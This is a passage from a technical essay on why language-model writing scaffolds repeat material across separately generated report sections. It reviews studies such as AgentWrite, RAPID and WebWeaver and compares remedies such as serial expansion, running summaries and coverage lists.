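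The definition of the type is narrower than restatement in one respect, because it describes agents that pile up material when they lack substance or organisation. A report with plenty of substance could repeat its background in every section and not fit that description. The boundaries between types are also uncertain. Redundancy tended to occur with disordered structure and with a failure to combine sources, so a coder might have recorded some repetitive reports under those headings. An LLM judge agreed well with human experts, but the researchers report agreement only for the three broad groups of reasoning, retrieval and generation. Agreement at that level could be high even if the judge and the experts often disagreed about which reports were redundant.

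The 2.51 percent is compatible with Fan and colleagues' finding that repetition was common in pairs of paragraphs, because their judge took off a point for a minor repeat, while DEFT's coders were looking for the main reasons a report had failed. The low share still helps in deciding what to fix first, since invented content and missing research were much more frequent failures in these reports than obvious redundancy.

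## Why separate calls produce the same passages

AutoSurvey's near-identical subsections could have several causes, and each would need a different fix. Five causes are plausible in most scaffolds, and they often act together.

### Each section decides alone what to explain

When the model writes the cost section of the battery report by independent expansion, it must either explain what a solid electrolyte is or assume the reader already knows. Explaining is safer, because an unnecessary definition wastes a few seconds, while a missing one can make the section hard to follow. The same reasoning applies in the other seven calls, so the report repeats the explanation even though including it was sensible in each section.

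Suppose each of the eight sections explains the solid electrolyte with probability 0.6, independently of the rest. The expected number of explanations is 8 × 0.6 = 4.8. The chance that no section explains it is 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007, so the chance of at least one explanation is above 0.999. If the reader needs only the first, the expected number of surplus mentions is

8 × 0.6 − (1 − 0.4⁸) ≈ 3.8.

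Fewer than one report in 100 would explain the term exactly once.

The 0.6 is an invented figure. A designer could try to lower the real figure by telling every call to define fewer terms, but then some terms might never be defined.

| Probability in each section | Expected explanations | Chance of no explanation | Expected surplus mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 0.07% | 3.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 5.8% | 1.5 |
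| 0.125 | 1.0 | 34% | 0.3 |

If each of the eight sections independently explains the term with probability 0.125, the average is one explanation per report, but only 39 percent of reports would contain exactly one. About a third would never explain the term, and about a quarter would explain it at least twice. No other shared probability gives a higher chance of exactly one explanation. For one section to explain the term and the other seven to omit it reliably, the calls need either access to one another's text or an instruction from the scaffold that specifies which section should explain it.

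The eight decisions are probably not independent, because the same model is answering eight similar prompts and will tend to decide the same way each time. The expected number of explanations is still 4.8, but they are concentrated in fewer reports. In the extreme case, 60 percent of reports would contain all eight explanations and 40 percent would contain none, and the expected surplus would rise to 4.2.

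*RAPID* (2025), which describes a system that retrieves sources and writes long articles from them, comes close to a direct test. When its designers replaced the stage that writes from a plan with GPT-4o writing the sections in parallel, the articles became redundant because each section covered several aspects of the topic by itself. Scores for organisation and factuality also fell. But the change removed both the writing plan and access to neighbouring text, so either loss could have caused the redundancy.

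LangChain, which makes tools for building applications on language models, had a similar experience with its research agent. According to LangChain's *Agent Architecture*, earlier versions wrote the sections in parallel, which was fast but produced disjoint reports. The company kept parallel agents for the research but had the model write the report in one go. Disjoint sections don't necessarily repeat one another, so this is better evidence of poor coordination in general than of repetition.

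A detailed plan doesn't fully prevent repetition. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a system in which each parallel writer receives the user's query, the complete plan and one assignment. The plan lists each section's scope, its research questions and the cases it must cover. The system still allows for overlap, with an editing stage that selects which section should keep the repeated material. A plan like this divides up the main subjects, but it may not list a definition that five sections need.

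### One model gives similar answers to similar prompts

Missing information explains why several sections define the same term, but not why the definitions are so alike. Eight people working separately from the same outline might also each define the term, but probably with different examples and emphasis.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much one model's replies vary when it answers the same request repeatedly. They collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a social media page motto. They used an embedding model to score how similar the replies were in meaning. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to one request was above 0.8. Random pairs of replies from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

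That contrast exaggerates the effect, because most of the random pairs answered different requests and had little reason to be alike. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, paired replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they separated the ideas, and 20 to 32 percent of the pairs scored above 0.8. Two replies can therefore score high just because they share a subject and a style.

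Some of the effect remains after this correction. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 roughly two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected new replies from 15 more recent models and found an average similarity of 0.805 within each model. Their most telling result, which doesn't depend on embeddings, came from 750 metaphors about time, 50 from each of the 15 models. They had a language model record what each metaphor compared time to, and a river appeared in 80.5 percent of them.

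Section calls differ from these experiments because each prompt names a different heading. Even rewording a prompt has some effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors that avoided clichés or the obvious choice, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the replies that the labelling model could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and Jiang and colleagues found identical phrases even in replies to paraphrased requests. A new heading changes the task far more than a paraphrase does, so whole sections should differ more than these replies did. Sections are still likely to be similar where they share a smaller task. If sections 1, 3 and 6 all define a solid electrolyte, for example, all three may contrast it with a liquid that can burn.

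Using a different model for each section would probably not help much. Average similarity between the replies of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases. More random sampling also had a limited effect. With settings intended to increase variety, 61.2 percent of reply pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

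Varied wording also doesn't help with shared background, which needs to be explained only once. If eight sections each explain what a solid electrolyte is, seven of the explanations are surplus, however original they are. Differently worded prompts are more useful where each section needs its own example or line of argument.

### Each call writes a complete piece

Developers fine-tune models on requests paired with complete replies, which often begin with an introduction and end with a conclusion. A call for one section looks like any other request, so the model may write the section like a short article, with its own introduction and conclusion. In a single reply of 8,000 words, an introduction and a conclusion of 60 words each would make up 1.5 percent of the text. In eight separate sections of 1,000 words, each with an introduction and a conclusion of that length, they would make up 12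 percent.

The best evidence for this cause comes from AgentWrite, because its calls include the earlier text. Bai and colleagues read GPT-4o's replies to 58 requests for 2,000 words or more, written with and without AgentWrite. AgentWrite reduced the number of poor replies from 20 to 5, but the writing could seem mechanical, "ending almost every paragraph with a summary or outlook". Those "paragraphs" are AgentWrite's sections, and missing information can't explain how they end.

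The openings of sections in AgentWrite's article on the Roman Empire show the same tendency. The first section introduces the empire as "one of history's most influential civilizations", and the fifteenth introduces it again as "an epochal force in world history", although the prompt by then contained the previous fourteen sections. This is a single example, and the plan included a summary in the last section, which makes a broad opening more likely. The writing prompt also allowed a subtitle for each section, which may have led the model to write each one as a separate article.

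Stock phrases are another sign of the habit. *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) describes a tool that samples 12 short replies to a prompt and steers new text away from what they have in common. For creative prompts, the tool has to identify clichés each time because they depend on the topic. For technical prompts, a fixed list was enough, because phrases such as "let's delve into", "as you can see" and "in summary" appear regardless of subject. Penalising the listed or extracted phrases made them less frequent with almost no loss of coherence. This is useful for improving style, but a model can still write a redundant summary without using any of the penalised phrases.

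The repetition can also carry over to text written in a single call. Bai and colleagues trained a model on articles produced by AgentWrite, and its long replies contained awkward transitions and some repeated patterns. It scored 87.5 out of 100 for coherence, compared with 90.6 for the ordinary chat version. They attribute the lower score to the section-by-section training examples, but the two models also wrote replies of very different lengths, which could explain part of the difference.

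A scaffold can counter this habit by telling the model that it is writing the middle of a document and should start with the first new point and stop after the last. Running the same calls with and without this instruction would show how much of the introductory and closing text comes from the habit.

### Headings overlap, or sections share a few sources

Two headings can require the same material, as when the battery report's sections on electrode contact and on manufacturing both need to explain poor contact. Including the first section's text in the second call would help only if the model then left out material that the second heading seemed to require. It would be better to have the sections answer different questions, such as why contact fails inside the cell and how a factory can prevent it, or to merge them.

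Sections with clearly separate headings can still repeat each other if they draw on the same evidence. In *Wyvern* (2026), a system for producing illustrated reports, the model writes all the main sections at the same time, and each call has access to summaries of every source. In each call, the model has to choose the most important content for that section. If one summary contains a striking estimate of battery prices, the sections on cost, electric cars and the industry's outlook could all use it, and each might explain where it came from.

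*SearchArt* (2026) describes another research system, in which each chapter call receives the original request, its own part of the outline and only the evidence that the outline has tagged for it. This should keep the price estimate out of chapters that don't need it. But if the system found only three good sources on solid-state batteries, the outline would probably tag them for several chapters, and those chapters would repeat the same facts.

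Fan and colleagues suspect this cause in the commercial research systems, but they did not test it because they could see only the citations in the finished reports, not how the systems had divided the evidence.

Their citation data allow a rough check. They counted pairs made up of a claim and a source cited for it. Gemini's reports, which had the most repetition, also had the fewest pairs for their length, averaging about 8 per 1,000 tokens, compared with about 16 for OpenAI's, 20 for Perplexity's and 21 for Qwen's. But OpenAI and Qwen had almost the same redundancy score despite their different densities, and the count doesn't show how many distinct sources a report used, since thirty claims could all cite one article. A better test would give the same section calls either one shared set of sources or a separate set for each section, and then count the repeated points.

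### The word quota exceeds the material

Suppose the cost section has a quota of 1,000 words, but the available sources support only 400. The model can stop early, add details from its training, invent something, or fill the space with background and general remarks. Background is easy to produce because every prompt includes the topic. If other sections have the same shortage, the model may add the same background to them.

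Bai and colleagues saw an extreme version of this when they prevented GLM-4-9B from ending its replies to requests such as one for an article on the Roman Empire. The text it added was repetition, sometimes of single words or emojis, and had no meaningful content.

This result is only suggestive for a quota in a prompt, because a model can fall short of a quota, as GPT-4o often did. A model also gets the quota before it starts writing, so it can plan more examples or greater detail. In the forced test, the model had to continue after finishing an answer. The test also required lengths far beyond this model's usual range, while 1,000 words is an ordinary length for a section.

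The model also hadn't run out of things to say, since there is far more to write about the Roman Empire than fits into one short reply. The test therefore shows that a model with plenty of material left can still repeat itself when the program prevents it from stopping. It doesn't show what happens when a section of normal length has too little evidence.

Length quotas may also bring out useful material. When AgentWrite planned the sections and their lengths, GPT-4o's score for breadth and depth on the test requests rose from 78.1 to 83.1 out of 100, while its clarity score fell from 93.8 to 89.6. The judge was told to ignore length, but a longer text can contain more facts and more filler. AgentWrite also changed the whole writing procedure, so these changes may not be due to the quotas alone.

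To isolate the effect of a length quota, a researcher could ask for the same section from the same sources at 300, 600 and 1,000 words and count the points in each version. If the 1,000-word version made no more points than the 600-word version, the extra words would be padding or restatement. A designer can avoid the problem by setting the length after gathering the material, or by giving a maximum and telling the model to stop when it has covered its points. Even without a quota, training that rewards longer replies could still make a model pad.

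### A comparison from clinical records

A study of a different task shows how much redundancy can depend on the outputs a scaffold is designed to produce. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) examines the output of a program that processed 167,034 patient case reports. For each patient, language models extracted details such as medications, wrote questions and answers, made recommendations and produced a summary. Of the 2.51 billion tokens in the complete output, 79.4 percent were redundant.

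The summaries were the exception. Only 0.0005 percent of their text duplicated other text (about 240 of 48.3 million tokens), compared with 70.6 percent in the recommendations. The program requested one summary for each patient and didn't attach the original case report to it. Because the models and case reports were the same, Lazem and Teahan conclude that redundancy on this scale depends on the design of each kind of output and is not an inevitable result of using a language model.

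That supports checking the scaffold before blaming the model, but the comparison with report sections is loose. Most of the redundancy came from the program, which had copied passages from the case reports into the records of individual facts. These copies made up 67.5 percent of all the output, and text that a model had generated more than once made up 11.9 percent.

The counting method also makes the summaries look less repetitive. A generated text counted as a duplicate only if it matched an earlier one exactly. Two short recommendations to monitor blood pressure can easily match, but two summaries of nearly 300 tokens almost never will, even if they share several sentences. If eight sections of the battery report repeated the same definition of a solid electrolyte but otherwise differed, this method would count no duplicates. A looser check on a sample of the generated text found few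 additional matches, but it also compared whole texts and required them to be very similar.

A compression program, which shortens text by using its repeated patterns, reduced the summaries by 81 percent. Lazem and Teahan attribute this to similar phrasing and structure across patients, so the summaries were less varied than the duplicate count suggests. Most of the duplicates counted are also a different kind of repetition, because the program looked for matches across all patients. A doctor reading about one patient loses nothing if another patient's record contains the same advice.

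There was only one summary per patient, but the summaries also contained no copied source text and didn't have to follow the fixed templates that shaped many of the other outputs. Lazem and Teahan did not separate the effects of prompts, templates and the models' own tendencies on the repeated text, so we can't conclude from this contrast that making fewer calls about a subject would by itself have removed the duplicates.

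## Giving each call the text already written

If sections repeat one another because each call lacks the others' text, the obvious remedy is serial expansion, which writes the sections in order and includes the earlier ones in each call. The call for the battery report's cost section would then contain the definition of a solid electrolyte from section 1, so the model could use the term without explaining it. AgentWrite is the most direct test of this remedy, because its writing calls contain all the earlier sections and an instruction not to repeat them.

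### AgentWrite in series and in parallel

Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 120 writing requests in three ways: in a single pass, through AgentWrite with the sections written one after another, and through a version of AgentWrite that wrote all the sections in parallel. They used AgentWrite only for the 58 requests for 2,000 words or more, so the other 62 requests have the same single-pass replies in all three sets. GPT-4o also scored the replies on six qualities from 1 to 5, and the researchers reported the results on a 100-point scale.

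| Score | Single pass | Serial | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, all 120 requests | 95.2 | 93.3 | 88.5 |
| Clarity, all 120 requests | 93.8 | 89.6 | 86.9 |
| Overall quality, 31 requests for 2,000 to 4,000 words | 93.0 | 90.2 | 85.6 |
| Overall quality, 27 requests for more than 4,000 words | 85.3 | 87.5 | 80.9 |

The differences in the first two rows look smaller than they are because more than half of the replies are identical. Serial writing beat parallel writing by 4.8 points on coherence, but that whole gap must come from the 58 long requests. On those, it was about 10 points, or roughly half a point on the judge's original scale. When the researchers ran the judge three times, the overall quality scores moved by only about half a point in 100, so chance variation in judging is unlikely to explain the gap.

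The two AgentWrite versions also wrote texts of similar length, judging by their scores for how close they came to the requested length. Single-pass replies were much shorter. For the 27 longest requests, which asked for 8,000 words on average, GPT-4o wrote 1,549 words in a single pass. The tested version of GPT-4o could return at most 4,096 tokens, or around 3,000 words, so it could not have met those requests. Shorter replies have less room for repetition, so the high coherence score for single-pass writing doesn't show that it prevents repetition.

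Nobody counted repeated points in these texts. Parallel writing scored 80.6 for breadth and depth, against 83.1 for serial writing, which may be an indirect sign of repetition. The texts were similar in length, so parallel sections that spent more words on the same background would have had fewer left for anything else. But parallel writing scored lower on all six qualities, including relevance and accuracy, so the judge may have marked it down for some other reason. Some repetition may also not have affected the scores, because a judge that reads a whole text at once can miss it.

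The evidence that serial writing beats parallel writing comes entirely from this judge. Bai and colleagues also read the 58 long replies themselves, but they compared only single-pass and serial writing. Serial writing produced fewer poor replies and raised the number of high-quality ones from 20 to 26. Some of that improvement probably had little to do with giving each call the earlier text. In a single pass, GPT-4o often answered the longest requests with just an outline, and it wrote in generalities when users asked for papers or reports. Splitting the work could fix the first problem even if no call were given text from another section.

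Some evidence supports trusting GPT-4o as the judge. Across 480 texts, its scores correlated at 0.51 with those of human readers, close to the 0.55 between one reader and another. Neither correlation is high, so readers disagree with each other about the quality of long texts almost as much as they disagree with GPT-4o.

The result also dates from 2024. AgentWrite improved GPT-4o's quality on the longest requests, but it did not do the same for three open-weight models of the same period. The score for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 74.7 to 71.5, and the scores for the two smaller models barely changed. Bai and colleagues did not run the parallel version with these models.

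### What the model repeated with the text in view

Serial writing did not remove repetition. Bai and colleagues found that, besides adding the closing summaries and outlooks, GPT-4o sometimes restated content from earlier paragraphs, even though those paragraphs were in the prompt.

The instruction not to repeat earlier text may be part of the problem, because a model can follow it by not copying the draft and still make the same point in new words. The plan can also conflict with the instruction, because each call includes a plan entry written before any of the text, and that entry may require material that an earlier section has already used.

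Another weakness of serial writing is that each call includes the earlier sections but not the later ones. Suppose the model explains in section 1 of the battery report why ceramic electrolytes are expensive, though the explanation belongs in section 6. When it reaches section 6, it must either repeat the explanation or write a cost section without its main point. Having section 1 in the prompt reveals this problem but doesn't solve it. The plan in the first call listed a section on cost, but a heading doesn't specify how much to leave for that section.

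### Writing in order of dependency

*RAPID* describes a scaffold that writes sections in order of dependency rather than from the top of the outline to the bottom. Once the outline is ready, the model lists which sections must exist before it can write each of the others. According to the planning prompt, a background section needs no other sections, while an introduction or a conclusion needs all of them. The scaffold can therefore write the introduction after the sections it introduces. At least for introductions, this should reduce the risk that an early section uses up material that belongs to a later one.

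The plans that GPT-4o made for RAPID averaged 8.4 sections and 11.9 dependencies, or about 1.4 dependencies per section. In a series of eight sections, each follows 3.5 others on average. A scaffold can write sections at the same time if they don't depend on one another, which is faster than writing every section in series.

When RAPID's designers replaced the plan with parallel writing, an LLM judge's score for organisation fell from 4.61 to 4.47 on a five-point scale, and the share of factual claims that a separate check supported fell from 48.8 to 45.0 percent. The designers also noticed redundancy in the parallel articles but give no count of it.

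The score for information diversity in the same test was 0.650 with and without the plan, but this doesn't show that the parallel articles were just as varied. The notes to the results describe the score as the diversity of the information the system found by searching, not of the finished articles. Removing the writing plan doesn't change the search, so the score could hardly have changed, however much the articles repeated themselves.

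RAPID's calls may not contain any earlier text. Its section-writing prompt has a slot labelled "The other sections of the page", which could hold either headings or finished sections. The formula for the same step includes the topic, the plan, the outline and the retrieved sources, but no earlier sections. The slot probably holds finished text, because *RAPID* defines a dependency as content from other sections that the model has to refer to, and the order of writing would make little sense if no call received the sections written before it. If the slot held only headings, the test would show the value of a plan but not the value of including earlier text.

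A sample article about AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, shows both the use and the limits of this approach. The plan places the section on AlphaFold's development before the one on its algorithm and links the two. Yet both sections include the claim, in the same words, that AlphaFold 2 achieved "near-experimental accuracy in many cases". Either the scaffold did not pass the development section to the call that wrote the algorithm section, or it did and the model repeated the claim anyway.

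The development section also mentions AlphaFold's public database and its more than 200 million protein structures. The article has a separate section on that database, but the plan lists only the applications section as its dependency. A call that included only the sections named in the plan would therefore omit the earlier mention. The planning prompt has the model choose sections that would help the new one read well, which are not always the ones it is likely to repeat.

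### WebWeaver keeps the text and DeepWriter shortens it

*WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system with one writer that works through the outline in order. For each section, the writer fetches the evidence that the outline cites, considers it alongside the earlier sections, and then writes. The system then replaces the evidence with a short placeholder but leaves the finished section in the context. By the end of a typical report, the writer's context holds about 26,000 tokens of its own text, but only the evidence for the current section.

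Li and colleagues tested this design against a writer that saw all the collected evidence, about 67,000 tokens on average. On 100 research tasks, the selective writer scored 49.79 for readability, against 43.82 for the other, and 50.02 for insight, against 42.72. The comparison changed the evidence the writer saw but not the earlier text. They also say writing sections separately makes content and style incoherent, which may well be true, but they did not test a version of WebWeaver that worked that way.

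The result may still apply in part to serial expansion, because a large amount of loosely relevant material in the prompt seems to have made the writing worse, and most of the earlier text in a long report is only loosely relevant to the next section. The section on electric cars needs to take account of what the report has said about range and charging, but probably not of four pages on ceramics. It remains to be tested whether earlier sections distract a model as much as unused evidence does.

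*DeepWriter* (Mao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives each call a summary of every finished section, partly to prevent repetition. The printed section-writing prompt labels these summaries as content already written in previous sections, which suggests the full text. The prompt also tells the model to avoid repeating content that those sections cover. This instruction is clearer than AgentWrite's because it applies to points as well as wording.

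The algorithm and the prompts also differ on when the model gets this history. In the algorithm, the model has it when drafting a section but not when refining the draft. In the printed prompts, the final writing step has a slot for earlier content but the drafting step does not. A model that refines a section without the history could put back background that the draft had left out. Mao and colleagues include a heading for tests of DeepWriter's separate parts but report no results under it, so the paper doesn't show whether giving the model the history helps.

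### Tests with newer systems

Experiments support writing a report by section rather than all at once. *FS-Researcher* (2026) describes a system that writes by section. When the system wrote the whole report at once instead, its readability score fell by 4.80 points to 46.46 and its insight score fell by 8.80 points to 45.64. *FS-Researcher* attributes the advantage of writing by section to the frequent chances to return to the outline and the collected notes. *ViDR* (2026), which describes a system for illustrated reports, makes a similar comparison and also favours writing by section. It attributes the benefit to supplying the relevant evidence for each section. Neither comparison separates the effect of providing earlier text from the effects of shorter tasks and better-sorted evidence.

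*Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing how much earlier output a call should contain. Its system prepares salespeople for customer meetings, and each research step receives only the results it depends on. For example, the step that matches a product's features to a customer's problems receives the results of two earlier steps, one on the features and one on the problems. Choubey and colleagues report that this restriction contributes to the system's performance. But they tested it on research steps, which aim to find information, whereas a section has to fit into a document that someone will read from start to finish.

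None of these experiments changes only whether a section call contains the earlier sections while keeping the model, outline and evidence the same. AgentWrite's 2024 comparison is still the closest.

Despite that result, several newer systems write each section without the full text of the earlier ones. *CogGen* (2026) writes sections in parallel, using a shared outline to keep them consistent, and reviews the whole draft afterwards. *SearchArt* isolates each chapter to save time and keep irrelevant material out of the prompt. *TVIR* (2026) writes sections in order but includes only the titles, summaries and subheadings of earlier ones. Their designers evidently think that the drawbacks of including the full text outweigh the benefits, or that they can deal with the repetition later.

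### What rereading costs

If a report has ten sections of 1,500 tokens each, the calls together read

1,500 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9) = 67,500

tokens of earlier text to produce a report of 15,000. In general, *n* sections of *L* tokens require *L* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens of rereading, so doubling the number of sections roughly quadruples the amount.

| Sections of 1,500 tokens | Length of report | Earlier text read | Tokens read per token written |
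|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 67,500 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 30,000 | 285,000 | 9.5 |
| 40 | 60,000 | 1,170,000 | 19.5 |

The constraint is money, because providers charge for each token a model reads, though usually less than for each token it writes. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, rereading 67,500 tokens for the ten-section report costs as much as writing another 13,500, which nearly doubles the report's price. For 40 sections, rereading would cost almost four times as much as writing. The earlier text would still fit in the context window, since even the last of the 40 calls would include only 58,500 tokens of it, and current windows hold far more.

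A scaffold can avoid much of this expense if the provider stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt begins the same way. AgentWrite's prompts suit this arrangement because the request, the plan and the earlier text come first and the entry for the new section comes last. In the ten-section report, 13,500 of the 67,500 tokens would be new, and the other 54,000 would be text the system had already processed. If the scaffold put the new section's instructions at the top, every prompt would begin differently and the provider could reuse little.

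Reusing stored work doesn't recover the time lost by writing sections in order. Bai and colleagues report that their small long-writing model takes about 55 seconds to produce 10,000 tokens on one graphics processor. At that speed, ten sections of 1,500 tokens would take about 83 seconds in series and about 8 seconds in parallel, given enough processors. A delay of about a minute hardly matters to someone who waits half an hour for the research behind a report. The delay matters more when each section needs its own searches, because those also run one after another.

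Writing sections in isolation doesn't always reduce the number of tokens read, either. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* describes a system in which the writers work without one another's text, but the editors who later remove the overlap receive the complete draft. If all ten sections needed revision, one editor for the whole report and ten for the sections would together read 165,000 tokens, well over twice as many as in serial expansion. The system can read fewer when only a few sections need revision.

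### Earlier text as a pattern to copy

Including earlier sections in the prompt may also encourage repetition, because language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts. Suppose section 1 of the battery report ends with a sentence about the bright future of solid-state cells. The prompt for section 2 then contains one example of this kind of ending, and if the pattern holds, the prompt for section 8 contains seven. The model could continue the pattern while still following an instruction not to repeat any particular point.

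AgentWrite's closing summaries could come from the model copying its earlier sections, but they would also appear if it wrote each section as a complete piece. Counting the summaries by position could help distinguish the two explanations. If the model copies its earlier sections, summaries should become more common towards the end of a serial text. In a parallel text, their frequency should not depend on position, apart from a final section that the plan sets aside for a summary. Bai and colleagues had both kinds of text but did not report such a count.

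Bai and colleagues also took about 100 long texts by models they had trained on AgentWrite's output and measured how well two other language models could predict each successive word. Prediction improved towards the end of the texts, which they took as evidence that the later parts build on the earlier ones. But a text also becomes easier to predict when it reuses its own phrases and sentence patterns, so partly repetitive texts would give much the same result. Counting repeated points in the same texts would help to separate the two explanations.

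A model may also follow the argument of earlier sections too closely. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* warns that when a system researches and writes from a growing draft, early findings can shape the narrative and bias later searches towards the same perspectives. In the battery report, if the first section presents fire safety as the main reason for the technology, the model could look for fire risks when it writes about manufacturing and cars as well. Each section might contain new facts and still return to the same theme. Writing the sections in parallel avoids this influence, but they may still share a theme because they come from the same model and outline.

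Some imitation is desirable, because a report should call the electrolyte by the same name throughout and keep a steady tone. *RAPID* attributes the inconsistent style of its parallel articles to a lack of context. A scaffold could try to keep the consistency but reduce copied introductions and summaries by cutting the opening and closing sentences from each earlier section before adding it to the next prompt. The model would still see the terms and nearly all the points. If sections written this way ended in summaries less often than sections written from the full text, imitation would be part of the cause of those summaries.

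## Giving each call a list, a summary or a fixed scope

To avoid repeating earlier sections, a model needs the points they made, but not necessarily their exact wording. A scaffold can provide these points in a few hundred tokens, instead of the thousands needed for the full text, and the prompt then contains no earlier closing paragraphs for the model to imitate.

### A running summary

The writer in *TVIR* receives only the titles, summaries and subheadings of earlier sections. For section 4 of the battery report, on manufacturing, the prompt might contain the heading "Electrolyte materials", the subheadings "Ceramics" and "Polymers", and a one-sentence summary saying that section 2 compares them. This would show that the comparison exists, but not that section 2 also explained why some ceramics react with moist air.

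These summaries may describe the plan rather than the finished text. TVIR's outline includes a short summary of each section before the model writes the sections. The description of the writing stage doesn't specify whether the scaffold reuses that summary or makes a new one. A summary from the outline would omit anything the model added while writing.

*TVIR* gives reduced redundancy as one purpose of this context but does not test whether the context achieves this. Its ablation study removes the research notes, the image search and the chart generator one at a time, but not the context from earlier sections. The main results don't measure redundancy separately either, and the closest measure is a writing quality score that combines conciseness with organisation, clarity and style. Three versions of TVIR's system scored between 69.2 and 69.9 out of 100, and six commercial systems scored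 between 66.9 and 72.2.

*RH-RAG* (Singh, 2026) describes a system for organisations that cannot send confidential documents to an outside provider. It uses small models that run on the organisation's own computers, and it gives the writing model two summaries. The local summary describes the previous section in one or two sentences, so that the next section can continue from it. The global summary covers the whole document so far, including its main facts. After each section, a model fine-tuned for summarising writes a new local summary and updates the global one. The writing prompt also includes instructions to keep continuity with earlier sections without repeating them, and to leave out conclusions unless the section's description calls for one.

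Singh's full sample, a guide to financial independence based on the book *Rich Dad Poor Dad*, breaks both instructions many times. Eight of the eleven sections before the final conclusion end with a paragraph that begins "In conclusion". Eight of the twelve sections advise readers to surround themselves with the right people. The second section also says that "it is important to have a long memory of the document's comprehensive guide", and then that a "short memory" of the guide is not enough. The model probably took these two phrases from labels attached to the summaries and presented them as financial advice.

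The summaries may have caused some of the repetition. Several sections on other subjects include a run of short sentences about cash flow, the right people and personal time, in almost the same words each time, which read like lines from a summary. A summary restates earlier points in sentences that are easy to copy, and the model seems to have copied them. This is one sample from a 7-billion-parameter model, so a current large model might do much better.

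The plan also contributed to the repetition, even though the planning prompt included an instruction to avoid overlapping sections. Section 4 of the guide introduces four kinds of earner: employees, self-employed people, business owners and investors. Section 10, "Four Income Types", covers the same four, so the model would have had to explain them again even with a perfect summary.

Singh compared the two summaries with the full earlier text and with no earlier context. The summaries worked best. The full text made longer documents worse, which Singh attributes to the small model's limited ability to use so much text. Without any context, the sections drifted and contradicted established facts. Singh gives no scores for these results and does not mention repetition. The result for full text may not apply to larger models with longer context windows.

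The main weakness of a running summary is that it leaves out small details, which are often what sections repeat. If the scaffold limits the summary to 300 tokens, the summary in the tenth section's prompt has about 33 tokens for each of the nine earlier sections. In a 40-section report, the last summary has fewer than 8 for each. A summary of the battery report's third section would keep its main point, that solid electrolytes touch the electrodes poorly, which would help the model avoid explaining it again. The summary would probably drop a passing estimate of battery prices, so the model might introduce the estimate again in both sections 6 and 7.

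### A coverage list

A coverage list records each point separately, so it can keep minor points as well as major ones. After each section, the scaffold prompts a model to extract the definitions, explanations, figures, examples and warnings that a later section might repeat. Each entry should give the point, the section it appears in and how fully that section explains it. The scaffold adds the entries to the list and includes the list in the next call, with an instruction such as "Treat these points as known. If you need one, refer to it in a clause."

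Before the model writes section 4 of the battery report, the list might read:

1. Solid electrolyte defined, with ceramics and polymers as examples (section 1, in full).
2. Liquid electrolytes can burn when a cell overheats (section 1, one sentence).
3. Ceramics conduct ions better than polymers but crack more easily (section 2, in full).
4. Some ceramics react with moist air (section 2, one sentence).
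5. Gaps between a solid electrolyte and the electrodes block ions (section 3, in full).

Without the list, section 4 might open like this:

"Solid-state batteries use a ceramic or a polymer in place of a flammable liquid. They are hard to mass-produce. Ions cannot cross a gap, so factories press the layers together to keep the solid in close contact with the electrodes."

With the list, it could open with its first new point:

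"Factories press the layers together to close the gaps described in section 3, but the pressure can crack a ceramic electrolyte."

The notes on how fully each section explained a point also matter. Entry 4 shows that section 2 mentioned moist air only briefly, so the manufacturing section can explain what the reaction does and why it requires very dry rooms. If the entry said only "reaction with moist air covered", the model might leave out an explanation the reader needs.

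Even a good list doesn't preserve the earlier wording, so section 4 might call the electrolyte a "separator" and leave the reader wondering whether this is a different part. If the extraction records a claim but not its supporting example, two sections may use the same example. Later sections may also repeat a point that the extraction missed.

A model can also repeat an explanation while referring back to the section that gave it. With entry 5 in the prompt, it might write, "As section 3 explained, a solid touches the electrodes at only a few places, which leaves gaps that ions cannot cross." Shorter entries, such as "gaps at the electrodes: see section 3", give the model less to copy but also less to build on. Limiting each reference to a single clause may help more, because a program or an editor can check that limit more easily than an instruction not to repeat.

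Some systems compare the new section with earlier ones before the writing call. *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with a planner and a writer for each section. The planner reads the plans of the earlier sections and chooses insights for the new one, each tied to two to five pieces of evidence. The writer then receives those insights and their evidence. The earlier plans work like a coverage list made in advance, so the scaffold doesn't have to extract one from finished text.

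*SurveyGen-I* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work similarly for literature surveys. One call reads the earlier subsections and their key terms and drafts a skeleton of the points to make. The calls that write the prose receive the skeleton and the sources, but not the earlier subsections.

A call that isn't given the earlier points can't copy them. But it also has no information about which terms have already been defined, so it may define "solid electrolyte" again unless the skeleton includes an instruction not to. This arrangement is therefore better at keeping the main arguments separate than at preventing repeated background.

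No published experiment seems to compare a coverage list with the full earlier text while keeping everything else the same. Zhao and colleagues provide an indirect comparison by running two systems on the same Qwen model: VeriTrace, which uses earlier plans instead of earlier text, and WebWeaver, which keeps its finished sections in the prompt. Across three runs of 100 research tasks, VeriTrace averaged 49.87 for readability and WebWeaver 49.23, on a scale where 50 matches an expert's reference report. The standard deviations between runs were 0.50 and 0.41, so the systems were about equally readable. This suggests that a system can manage without the earlier text if it has the earlier plans. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the plans, because the systems also do their research differently and the ablations removed only parts of the search process. The readability score also doesn't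 count repeated points.

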